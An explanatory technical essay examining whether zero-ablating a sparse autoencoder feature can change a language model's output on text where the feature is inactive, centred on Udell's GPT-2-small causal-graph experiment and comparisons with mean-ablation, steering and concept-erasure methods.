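# Does ablating a sparse autoencoder feature change a language model's output on text where the feature is inactive?

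## Features, sparse autoencoders and ablation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active on any one word. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inside of trained networks to work out how they arrive at their output. To learn what a feature does, researchers often ablate it, which means switching it off while the model is running and comparing the model's predictions with and without it. They usually do this on text where the feature is active. On text where the feature is inactive, one would expect ablation to leave the output unchanged. If the output does change, features may be less separate from one another than SAE users hope.

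### The residual stream and the logits

The question arose with GPT-2-small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Like other language models, it takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It is a transformer, in which an embedding turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers processes the vectors, and an unembedding turns each final vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

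*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vectors passed between a transformer's layers as a residual stream. Each token position has its own vector, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. If someone changes the stream halfway through the model, every later layer receives the changed vector, and the change remains unless a later layer cancels it.

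After the last layer, the unembedding produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change the probabilities.

### Neurons and superposition

Neurons, the individual units inside the MLP layers, would be the natural parts to study. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers can record all of them at once, silence or stimulate them, and try any input. But a single neuron rarely has one recognisable function. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

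The individual coordinates of the residual stream are also hard to interpret. They have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found single coordinates no more interpretable than random directions.

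The usual explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The hypothesis is that a network gives each feature one of these nearly orthogonal directions, and so stores more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. The benefit of storing more features outweighs the interference as long as most features are absent most of the time.

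Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which it could not occur, and still got neurons they could not cleanly interpret. They illustrate why with a toy network that has a single on/off neuron and must predict four equally common tokens, each indicated by its own feature. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for either of the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the network predicts better when the neuron responds to two features.

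### The autoencoder

With an SAE, researchers leave the neurons aside and look for the directions themselves. Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token. The SAE's two halves are:

```
f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n + error
```

The first line is the encoder. It compares x with one learned pattern per feature (a row of the matrix W_enc) and adjusts the results using two sets of learned constants, b_dec and b_enc. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, lists each feature's activation strength. A feature is active at a token if its entry in f is above zero, and inactive if the entry is zero.

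The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x. It starts from b_dec and adds each feature's decoder direction d_i, scaled by the activation f_i. The error is x minus this sum. A feature's encoder row determines whether it is active, and its decoder direction determines what it adds. The two vectors can differ. Cunningham and colleagues forced them to be equal, while Bricken and colleagues trained them separately.

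To train an SAE of this kind, researchers run the language model over a large amount of text, collect its vectors, and penalise both the squared length of the error and the sum of the activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero. Researchers also choose the number of features. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

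A feature in this sense is one entry of f together with its direction. A person or another language model later gives it a label, such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge".

The error can be large, and even a very large set of features leaves out some of what the model uses. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the stream at layer 2 of a small model, Pythia-70M, with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, when given a reconstruction from 16 million features, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

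### Which features count as active

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe in *Jumping Ahead* how a plain ReLU can produce false positives. A feature's pre-activation, the input to the ReLU, tends to be high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. But a low value can still be positive, and ReLU passes every positive value. Lowering b_enc would push these false positives below zero, but it would also reduce the true activations by the same amount, so the SAE would underestimate them.

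Their remedy, JumpReLU, has a threshold θ:

```
JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0
```

In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, every feature has its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) charts these thresholds for Gemma 2 2B, where they seem to rise from layer to layer.

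Gao and colleagues used a different rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. This makes the penalty on activations unnecessary.

Suppose, for example, that three features have pre-activations of 3.0, 0.4 and −1.2. Under ReLU, the first two are active. Under JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5, or TopK with k = 1, only the first is. On another token, the second feature again has a pre-activation of 0.4, but the other two have lower ones. The second feature is now active under TopK but still inactive under JumpReLU. Under TopK, then, a feature can go from inactive to active without any change in its own pre-activation, because the pre-activations of other features fell.

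BatchTopK, a variant described in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), runs this competition across a whole batch of tokens during training. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the competition, so BatchTopK then works like JumpReLU.

### What ablation adds to a list of examples

Researchers first collect texts on which a new feature is active and look for what the texts have in common. This worked very well for one feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active.

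This is still only a correlation. An SAE is trained on the model's activations, not its output, so a feature could reflect a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. To test what an SAE can find from the data alone, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and would have seemed clear to anyone who saw only the examples that activated them.

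Ablation tests whether a feature causally affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, computes f, sets one entry to zero, subtracts that feature's contribution from the stream and runs the remaining layers. A feature can be removed in more than one way, and the choice of method matters. Everything else is the same in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the intervention. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature in a short Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, the logit for "s", the token that comes next in "let's", fell most.

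A weakly active feature can affect a model's answer much more than a strongly active one. In one example, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the start of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated each active feature in turn to measure how much the answer "Sacramento" depended on it. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect, but ranked 97th and 70th by activation strength. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so this overlap should not be assumed to be typical.

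Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a good set of features. People should be able to interpret when each feature is active, its effect on later layers should fit that interpretation, and the features together should explain a significant portion of what the layer does. Read strictly, the second criterion also covers text where the feature is inactive. If ablating the Arabic feature changed the predictions for an English cookery column, either the label or the idea that the feature is a separate component would be wrong.

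### "Off-distribution" text and "sampled" passes

The question in this form comes from *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, a 2024 LessWrong post. Its author ablated features on randomly chosen web text, hoping to see no effect in what the post calls "off-distribution contexts", but saw what looked like noise. The post's terms "off-distribution" and "sampled", which it applies to forward passes, are easy to misread.

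The text in this test came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, so it was ordinary input for the model. It was "off-distribution" only for the features, which the author had picked out in one context, the string "Copyright (C", and which related to things like being inside brackets. The term normally describes input unlike a model's training data, on which the model may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to ablation. The features would probably be mostly inactive in a random snippet, but this is not guaranteed, since many web pages contain brackets.

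A forward pass is one run of the model over a text, from tokens to logits. The same text gives the same logits every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chance enters only if someone then samples the next token from the probabilities, and an ablation experiment can stop before that step. The author sampled only the texts. For each text, one can run the model with and without the ablation, and the difference between the outputs, however small, is a real effect of the ablation on that text. "Noise" can then only mean that the effects show no recognisable pattern from one text to the next.

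Bricken and colleagues argued that nobody can understand the enormous space of a network's internal states unless it splits into independent components that people can understand one at a time. If SAE features are such components, ablating one should have no effect wherever it has no role. "No role" could mean that the feature is inactive, or that it is active but later layers don't use it to predict the next token. A random web snippet can contain both kinds of token.

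## The GPT-2-small experiment behind the question

David Udell published *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* on LessWrong in July 2024. Cunningham and colleagues had ended their paper with an example of a circuit, a small set of SAE features that influence one another and together produce some behaviour. Udell wanted to know whether circuits in an ordinary language model are generally that easy to read. Most of the post describes the circuits he found. The result on random web text comes from a check near the end, which he covers in three sentences.

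### Building the graphs

GPT-2-small has twelve layers, and Udell attached one SAE to the residual stream at each of them. He then picked a short text and one token position in it, and went through the following steps:

1. Run the model on the text as normal and record the activation of every feature in every SAE.
2. Set a single feature in one layer to zero and run the model again.
3. Compare the next layer's features in the two runs. The differences are the effects of the ablated feature.
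4. Do the same for every other feature in every SAE.
5. Keep only the largest effects between each pair of layers, and of those only the ones that join up into chains of two or more links.

This gives a graph whose nodes are features and whose arrows show the sign and size of each effect. The label 5.10603 stands for feature 10,603 in layer 5. The search is slow because an SAE can have more than ten thousand features, and each must be ablated separately.

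Because of step 5, a graph could look clean even if there were a lot of weak crosstalk. If ablating a feature slightly disturbed thousands of unrelated features in the next layer, each disturbance would probably be too small to be included.

Udell also tested whether the effect of switching a feature off completely predicts the effect of weakening it. He scaled feature 3.953 by a range of factors and measured the response of feature 4.7780 in the next layer. The response was almost linear, with one jump. He tested only this pair of features, so the result may not hold for others.

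His main example was the text "Copyright (C". GPT-2-small gives a closing bracket a probability of 82.3% as the next token, and no other token reaches 1%. Udell obtained four graphs from the final position. He interpreted one as tracking whether the text is inside brackets, two as related to words that begin with C, and one as related to acronyms. In each graph, features with similar meanings seemed to pass an effect from layer to layer. Udell concluded that the residual stream acts like a working memory, in which a few strong features represent predictions about the next token and later layers keep or erase them.

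The four graphs partly overlap. Features 11.667 and 11.8100 in the last SAE appear in both the acronym graph and one of the C-word graphs, and the two graphs push them in opposite directions. This need not be a fault, since the model has to weigh evidence for an acronym against evidence for a word somewhere. But someone who ablates the acronym features should expect to disturb features that also belong to the C-word graph.

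### Tests on matching text

Udell next tested whether his interpretations held on new text. For each graph, he wrote a prompt where its features should matter, ablated the whole chain of features (the "path") at once, and recorded how the next-token probabilities changed. As a control, he ablated the same number of features in the same layers, using feature 0 from each layer's SAE.

The table lists the model's most likely next token for each prompt and how far its probability fell, in percentage points.

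| Path and layers | Prompt | Top token | Fall, path ablated | Fall, control ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, 3–7 | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")", 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| Acronyms, 4–10 | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI", 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |
| C-words, 3–9 | "According to a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, 1–10 | the same | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |

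Udell got the strongest result from ablating the bracket path. The model stopped predicting a closing bracket, including the variants with a full stop or comma attached, and the opening bracket's probability rose by 32.6 points. One commenter suggested reporting the closing bracket's fall as a share of its original probability, which makes the contrast with the control clearer, because ablating the path removed 100% and the control removed about 7%.

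Ablating the acronym path also had roughly the effect its label suggested. Before the ablation, the model predicted "DI" after "(F" with near certainty, completing "FDI". Afterward, its predictions shifted toward the endings of ordinary words. The ending "irms", for "Firms", gained the most, and the endings of "Facing" and "Failing" gained less.

On the C-word prompt, the model's top prediction was "NET", as in the technology site CNET. Ablating feature 0 in seven layers, as a control, removed that prediction almost as completely as ablating the path did, so the fall in "NET" is not evidence that the path has anything special to do with C-words.

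The tokens the model predicted instead are more informative. When Udell ablated the first C-word path, the model stopped completing words and predicted punctuation more often, with a full stop gaining 29.2 points and a comma 6.1. Under the matching control, it still completed words, but different ones, such as "Cred" and "Cough". This difference supports the label. The label for the second C-word path has weaker support. When Udell ablated that path, the model still completed words beginning with C, and "rain" (for "Crain") gained 5.2 points. The control reduced "iti" (for "Citi") by 6.2 points, more than the 4.9-point reduction from ablating the path.

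Percentage points also make the acronym control look more harmless than it was. A probability close to 100% hardly moves until the logits have changed a great deal. A fairer scale is the log-odds of the token:

```
log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))
         = the token's logit − ln(sum of exp(logit) over all other tokens)
```

The acronym control lowered the probability of "DI" from 99.9% to 98.4%, which reduced the odds from about 999:1 to about 62:1, a drop of roughly 2.8 in log-odds. The Lisp control lowered the probability of ")" by 3.0 percentage points, a larger fall, but lowered its log-odds by only 0.12. The acronym path lowered the log-odds of "DI" by about 8.3, so it still had a much stronger effect than its control. On this scale, only the Lisp control had almost no effect. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

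Ablating feature 0, an arbitrary choice, in each of several layers sometimes had a large effect, where one would hope for a small one. This could be a sign of crosstalk, or some of the control features could have been active on these prompts and doing something useful. Udell did not report their activations. He also used one fixed set of control features per path. Several random sets, matched to the path in activation strength, would have better shown how much damage to expect from ablating any comparable group of features.

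### Keeping only the path

The tests above check whether the model needs a path. Udell also ablated every SAE feature except those on the path, to test whether the path is enough by itself. The output degraded badly. He thought this happened because the ablated activations were too unlike anything the model normally handles, and he concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, in which the graph simply is the circuit, must be false.

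There are two possible reasons for the failure. The path might leave out things the model needs, such as features that carry the general topic or grammar of the text. Or the path might be fairly complete, but the later layers could not work properly on a residual stream with nearly everything else removed. Udell's test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because setting a feature to zero both removes information and makes the activations abnormal.

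A gentler method is mean-ablation, which replaces each activation with its average value over many texts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained models with few connections between their units, isolated the smallest circuit that could perform a given task, and mean-ablated every neuron outside it. The model did the task as well as before. When they instead deleted the few units in the circuit, performance dropped severely.

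So a small circuit can be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. But this experiment is only loosely comparable to the GPT-2-small one, because the researchers built their models to have simple circuits and ablated neurons, whereas Udell ablated SAE features. We can't tell from their result whether mean-ablation would have rescued Udell's paths.

### Random web text

The last check used random text from OpenWebText. Udell had hoped for no effect there but found effects he called "basically random". He thought this partly encouraging, since it fits the idea that a path has a consistent function only in the right context.

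A commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought the result was important and asked exactly what Udell had done. Udell replied that he had averaged the effects of ablation on the logits across hundreds of short snippets. He saw no real signal in the averages, "just a layer of noise due to the ablations". He added that this was a quick attempt, limited by what would fit in his graphics card's memory, and that more could be done.

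RogerDearnaley then suggested that if ablating a random feature has some apparently random effect where the feature doesn't apply, there is presumably crosstalk between features, and to some extent "(almost) everything depends on (almost) everything else". He did not find this very surprising in a system whose directions are only approximately orthogonal, but he saw a practical problem for a developer trying to make a model safer by finding and ablating many unwanted circuits. Each ablation might add some noise to the model's behaviour on unrelated text, and the total would presumably grow with the number of circuits. The developer might then have to train the model further on a broad range of text to restore its general performance.

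RogerDearnaley asked whether Udell also interpreted the result as crosstalk. Udell answered other comments but not this one, so he neither endorsed nor rejected that interpretation.

It also goes somewhat beyond the experiment. RogerDearnaley wrote of ablating "a random feature", but only the texts were random. Udell had kept features with unusually strong effects, so a typical feature might have weaker effects, both on text where it is active and on text where it is inactive.

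It is also unclear whether he ablated one feature at a time on the random text. He describes this check right after the one in which he kept only the path, while discussing whether the graphs as wholes are right. That suggests he again ablated whole paths, which had between five and ten features in the earlier tests, but the post doesn't confirm it. If he did, the noise is the combined effect of changes in several layers, and so a poor guide to what a single ablation does.

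### What the result leaves open

Udell did not say how large the noise was. The word could describe an average logit change of 0.001, which would make no practical difference to the output, or a change of 1, which multiplies the odds on a token by about 2.7. He also did not report how much the effects varied between snippets. An average can be close to zero even when the individual effects are large, because increases and decreases cancel.

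Udell reported no control on the random text. On the matching prompts, Udell could compare each path with feature 0 in the same layers. The same comparison on the random snippets would have helped show whether the paths caused more disturbance than usual or about as much as any other features would. The second possibility is plausible, given what feature 0 did to "NET".

In a footnote to a follow-up post in July 2025, Udell and collaborators acknowledged that the first post had not done this kind of validation at a suitable scale. They reported, without giving figures, that the results "do clean up at scale", when one ablates over a significant part of a dataset. This suggests that some of the original noise came from averaging over too few texts, and that a sensible pattern appears with more of them. They did not claim that the effect disappears on text where the features are inactive.

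Most importantly, Udell did not report whether the ablated features were active in the snippets. Some snippets almost certainly contained brackets, acronyms or words beginning with C, and ablating a feature where it is active should change the output. Without the activations, we cannot tell how much of the noise, if any, came from text where the features were inactive.

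## What zeroing a feature changes, and when it changes nothing

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* prints Udell's ablation function in one footnote and specifies in another that all the ablations are zero-ablations. We can therefore work out what the function does to an inactive feature without running it, which narrows down what could have happened on his random snippets.

### The edit, step by step

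The function is a hook, a piece of code that runs when the model reaches a chosen layer and can alter the residual stream before the next layer receives it. It takes the stream vector x at every position in the text and does the following:

1. Run x through the SAE's encoder to get each feature's pre-activation.
2. Apply ReLU, which gives the activations f.
3. Make a copy of f and set the ablated features to zero in it, at every position.
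4. Decode f into a reconstruction of x.
5. Decode the copy in the same way.
6. Subtract the reconstruction in step 4 from the one in step 5, and add the difference to the original x.

If i is the only ablated feature, the result is:

```
step 4:  b_dec + f_1 d_1 + … + f_i d_i + … + f_n d_n
step 5:  the same sum without f_i d_i
new x  = x + (step 5 − step 4)
       = x − f_i d_i
```

The constant b_dec and all the other features appear in both reconstructions, so they cancel. The SAE's error is also unaffected, because the hook edits the original x instead of replacing it with a reconstruction. A code comment describes this step as "hopefully canceling out autoencoder mangling", and algebraically it does.

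If feature i is inactive, f_i is already zero, so zeroing it leaves x unchanged. Even rounding should make no difference, since steps 4 and 5 run the same calculation on the same numbers. This holds for any rule that sets inactive features to exactly zero, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK.

The hook can also multiply a feature's activation by a nonzero factor c, which subtracts (1 − c) f_i d_i. An inactive feature stays at zero for any c, so scaling cannot activate it.

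Cunningham and colleagues call this edit "less-than-rank-one ablation". In their SAEs, a feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction and has length 1, so subtracting f_i d_i lowers the feature's pre-activation to exactly zero. If the encoder and decoder are trained separately, the pre-activation may not end at exactly zero. Running the edited vector through the SAE again may then show the feature still slightly active, even though the hook has subtracted its whole contribution.

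### Several positions, several layers

Because the hook edits every position, ablation is only sure to leave the logits at a position unchanged if the feature is inactive there and at every earlier position. Suppose the snippet is "The club (founded in 1902) plays in red" and the ablated feature tracks whether the text is inside brackets. The feature may be inactive at "red" but active at "founded". Ablation then changes the residual stream at "founded", later attention layers carry information from there to "red", and the prediction after "red" can change. Later positions don't matter, because attention in GPT-2 only uses the current and earlier positions.

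Udell also ablated whole paths, with features in up to ten layers. If every feature on a path is inactive at every position in the normal run, ablating the path leaves the logits identical. The stream reaches the first ablated layer unchanged, so the feature there is inactive and the hook changes nothing. The next ablated layer therefore receives the same input as in the normal run, so its feature is also inactive and the hook again changes nothing. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

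This argument fails if even one of the ablated features is active. If ablating a feature in layer 3 changes the residual stream, a layer 5 feature that was inactive in the normal run might become active, and the hook would then subtract that feature too.

### Where the noise can have come from

So with this code, ablating inactive features cannot add noise to the logits. If the logits changed on a random snippet, at least one ablated feature must have been active at some position in it. The average over hundreds of snippets could differ from zero even if the logits changed on only one of them.

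RogerDearnaley's comment was about contexts where a feature "doesn't apply", but a feature's label can fail to apply while its activation is above zero. Ablation then removes something from the residual stream. Crosstalk may well have spread the effect from there to unrelated tokens, but the result alone isn't evidence that it did. It is no evidence at all that a feature affects the output while inactive.

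One of Udell's controls ablated feature 0 in seven layers, which almost eliminated the prediction "NET" on the prompt ending in "report from C". By the same reasoning, at least one of those seven features must have been active somewhere in the prompt, so the control was less neutral than the arbitrary choice of feature 0 suggests.

According to a code comment, the treatment of the biases, b_dec and b_enc, "now" matches that of Joseph Bloom, who released SAEs for GPT-2-small, so an earlier version of the code apparently treated them differently. If Udell ran the random-text check with that version, the hook could have computed a positive activation for a feature that is inactive under the correct formula, and subtracted it. It is unclear from the post which version he used.

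### Other interventions on an inactive feature

Researchers use several other operations to test or control features, and most of them do change the stream when the feature is inactive. In the table, d_i has length 1, and the dot product x·d_i measures how far x extends along d_i.

| Operation on feature i | Change to x | Change if feature i is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | −f_i d_i | none |
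| Scaling by c | (c − 1) f_i d_i | none |
| Patching in the value g from another text | (g − f_i) d_i | g d_i |
| Mean-ablation, with mean m | (m − f_i) d_i | m d_i |
| Steering by an amount a | a d_i | a d_i |
| Direction removal | −(x·d_i) d_i | −(x·d_i) d_i |
| Zeroing i and passing on the reconstruction | −f_i d_i − error | −error |

Zero-ablation is a special case of patching, which replaces feature activations with other values, in this case all zeros. Cunningham and colleagues patched their model on a sentence about Alice and Bob, replacing some of its feature activations with those from a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". This kind of patch could activate a feature that was inactive in the Bob sentence.

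Mean-ablating a feature usually has a small effect at tokens where the feature is inactive. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, with an average strength of 5 when active, its mean over all tokens is 0.005. Mean-ablation adds that amount in the same direction, d_i, at every inactive token. The amount added would be much larger if the researcher took the mean over texts chosen because the feature is often active in them.

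Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose a different constant, the one that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss. Applied to an SAE feature, this would also change the stream on text where the feature is inactive, unless the best constant is zero. They list Gaussian noise as another method in use. Adding noise to a feature's value would change the stream on that text too, by a different amount each time.

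Steering adds a chosen amount of a feature's direction to push the model toward some behaviour. The amount doesn't depend on the feature's current activation, so steering can change the output on text where the feature is inactive, which is often its purpose.

The last row of the table describes an easy mistake. If the researcher replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, and compares the output with that of the unmodified model, the measured effect includes the SAE's entire reconstruction error. That error can be large enough to make a model visibly worse. Identical measured effects from ablating different inactive features would be a warning sign, because the error is the same each time. Using the reconstruction in the baseline run as well fixes the problem. The two runs then differ only by f_i d_i, which is zero when the feature is inactive, so ablating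 it has no effect.

### An example with two features

Direction removal is the operation most easily confused with zero-ablation. Both seem to take a feature out of the stream. A two-dimensional example shows how they differ:

```
decoder directions:  d_1 = (1, 0)        d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)
encoder rows:        e_1 = (1, −0.75)    e_2 = (0, 1.25)
```

There are no biases. Both decoder directions have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 5, the stream is 5 × d_2 = (3, 4). The encoder reads this correctly:

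```
feature 1:  1 × 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0
feature 2:  0 × 3 + 1.25 × 4 = 5
```

Zero-ablating feature 1 subtracts 0 × d_1, so the stream stays at (3, 4).

Removing feature 1's direction subtracts the stream's component along (1, 0), which leaves (0, 4). Feature 1 contributed nothing to that component, so the deleted part came entirely from feature 2. The effect depends on how later layers read the stream. A layer that reads along d_2 gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 before the removal and 3.2 after it. A layer that reads with e_2 gets 5 both times, because that row's first entry is 0.

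Given (0, 4), the SAE still has feature 1 inactive and feature 2 active at 5. Its reconstruction is still (3, 4), so the whole change goes into the error, which grows from zero to a length of 3. A researcher who looked only at feature activations would miss the damage and conclude that removing the direction had no side effects.

If feature 1 is also active, with strength 2, the stream becomes (5, 4), and the encoder correctly finds activations of 2 and 5. Reading along d_2 gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. The extra 1.2 is feature 1's strength of 2 multiplied by the overlap of 0.6. Zero-ablating feature 1 returns the stream to (3, 4), and the reading along d_2 falls from 6.2 to 5.

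Zero-ablation can therefore cause crosstalk, but only when the ablated feature is active. Although 5 is feature 2's true strength, a layer that learned to work with 6.2 in this kind of text may do worse when the value falls to 5.

Gao and colleagues ablated SAE features one at a time at layer 8 of GPT-2-small and measured how widely the effects spread over the vocabulary. They divided the square of the sum of the absolute logit changes by the sum of their squares, which gives n if n logits change equally and the rest don't change. The result for SAE features was 10–14% of the vocabulary, or the equivalent of 5,000 to 7,000 tokens. Zeroing a single coordinate of the residual stream, which is direction removal along one axis, gave about 60%, close to the 64% expected for random changes.

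An active feature therefore has a much more concentrated effect than a coordinate, but it still affects thousands of tokens. The measure doesn't include the size of the changes, so many could be negligible.

### When zero is an unusual value

Zero-ablation is distrusted in some settings because it can put a component into a state that never occurs in normal use. One researcher had this problem in 2026 while looking for the source of a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The feature was active when a word appeared for the second time within a short stretch of text. The candidates were the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer's attention. The researcher tested the heads on 2,000 sequences in which a pair of tokens, A B, was followed after a short gap by another A.

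Setting the output of head 3 to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggests that head 3 is the main source of the feature. But replacing that output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, which suggests that the head contributes nothing.

The researcher blamed zero-ablation, since head outputs were never exactly zero during training and zeroing one might have unpredictable effects. This is plausible, but mean-ablation also had a weakness, because the mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 produces a similar repetition signal in all of them, the mean contains that signal and mean-ablation leaves it in place. So the 7% rise doesn't show that head 3 is irrelevant. Better tests would replace the head's output with its mean over ordinary text, or with its output on a sequence without a repetition. The result also comes from only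 one layer of one model.

This problem affects SAE features less, because they are zero on most text. Ablating an active one can still produce an unusual combination, such as text with an open bracket but without the feature that usually accompanies it. The combination becomes more unusual as more active features are removed. Ablating an inactive feature doesn't cause this problem, because the feature is already at zero.

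### What removing whole directions does to a model

Much of the evidence on direction removal comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to delete a property such as grammatical category or gender from a model's internal vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used it in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to find out which properties Google's language model BERT relies on to predict words.

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's vectors, removes the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

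The table shows how often BERT then predicted the right word. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94%. It was this high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy, property removed | Accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
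| Named entities | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing 22 random directions lowered the score by only 0.14 percentage points. A single random direction accounts for 1/768 of a vector's squared length on average, so the effect of removing one would probably be hard to detect in these scores.

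An SAE feature's direction is not random, however. The model's activations may carry a lot of other information along that direction, as with feature 2 in the example above, so removing the direction could do more damage than the random control suggests. Elazar and colleagues also edited the vectors just before BERT's word-prediction step, so no later transformer layers could amplify or repair the change. An edit halfway through GPT-2-small might have a different effect.

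Elazar and colleagues checked whether INLP removed more than the intended property by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining the prediction step. Accuracy should recover if INLP had removed only that property. For syntactic dependency, it reached only 73.78%, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of this work with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average vector of all other classes to that class's average. The other method comes from *LEACE* (2023), which derives a formula for the smallest change that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept.

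For syntactic dependency, mean projection and LEACE each removed 41 directions. Accuracy fell from 94.12% to 79.49% with mean projection and to 86.82% with LEACE. Removing 41 random directions left it at 93.98% in the mean-projection control and 93.71% in the LEACE control. INLP used 779 projections and left accuracy at 8.74%. Its random control left accuracy at 4.67%, because 779 random directions cover all 768 dimensions and remove the entire original vector.

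Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also restored the correct labels. Accuracy recovered to almost 97% with mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87% with INLP. Most of INLP's extra damage therefore seems to come from removing so many directions, and carefully choosing a few can avoid much of it, but not all. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier findings that linear erasure also removes information the model needs for its task. It adds that previous attempts to keep more of this information gave up the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the concept.

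These experiments measure side effects, but not on text where the property is inactive in the SAE sense, because every word has a part of speech. The SAE features in question are much more active on some texts than on others, so zeroing them allows a comparison between those texts that direction removal does not.

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) picked out 695 SAE features in GPT-2-small whose activations rose with how story-like a text was, then ablated all of them on 394 new texts that people had rated. The more story-like the text, the more the ablation harmed the model's predictions, with a correlation of 0.83. When they ablated random sets of 695 features, the correlation was 0.01, because the harm was similar on all texts.

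One would expect this if ablation changed the output only where features are active, since a random set that large probably includes some active features on almost any text. The support is indirect, because Liu and colleagues compared whole texts and did not isolate passages where every ablated feature was inactive.

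## When a feature counts as inactive

Ablating an inactive feature cannot change the logits, so the noise on Udell's random snippets must have come from active features. Most SAE features are active on very few tokens, but a single activation anywhere in a snippet was enough to change the output from that point on.

Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens. If each token is an independent draw, the chance that the feature is active somewhere in a 50-token snippet is:

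```
one feature:    1 − 0.99^50  ≈ 0.40
ten features:   1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.99
```

Ten features is the length of Udell's longest path, so nearly every snippet would contain at least one activation.

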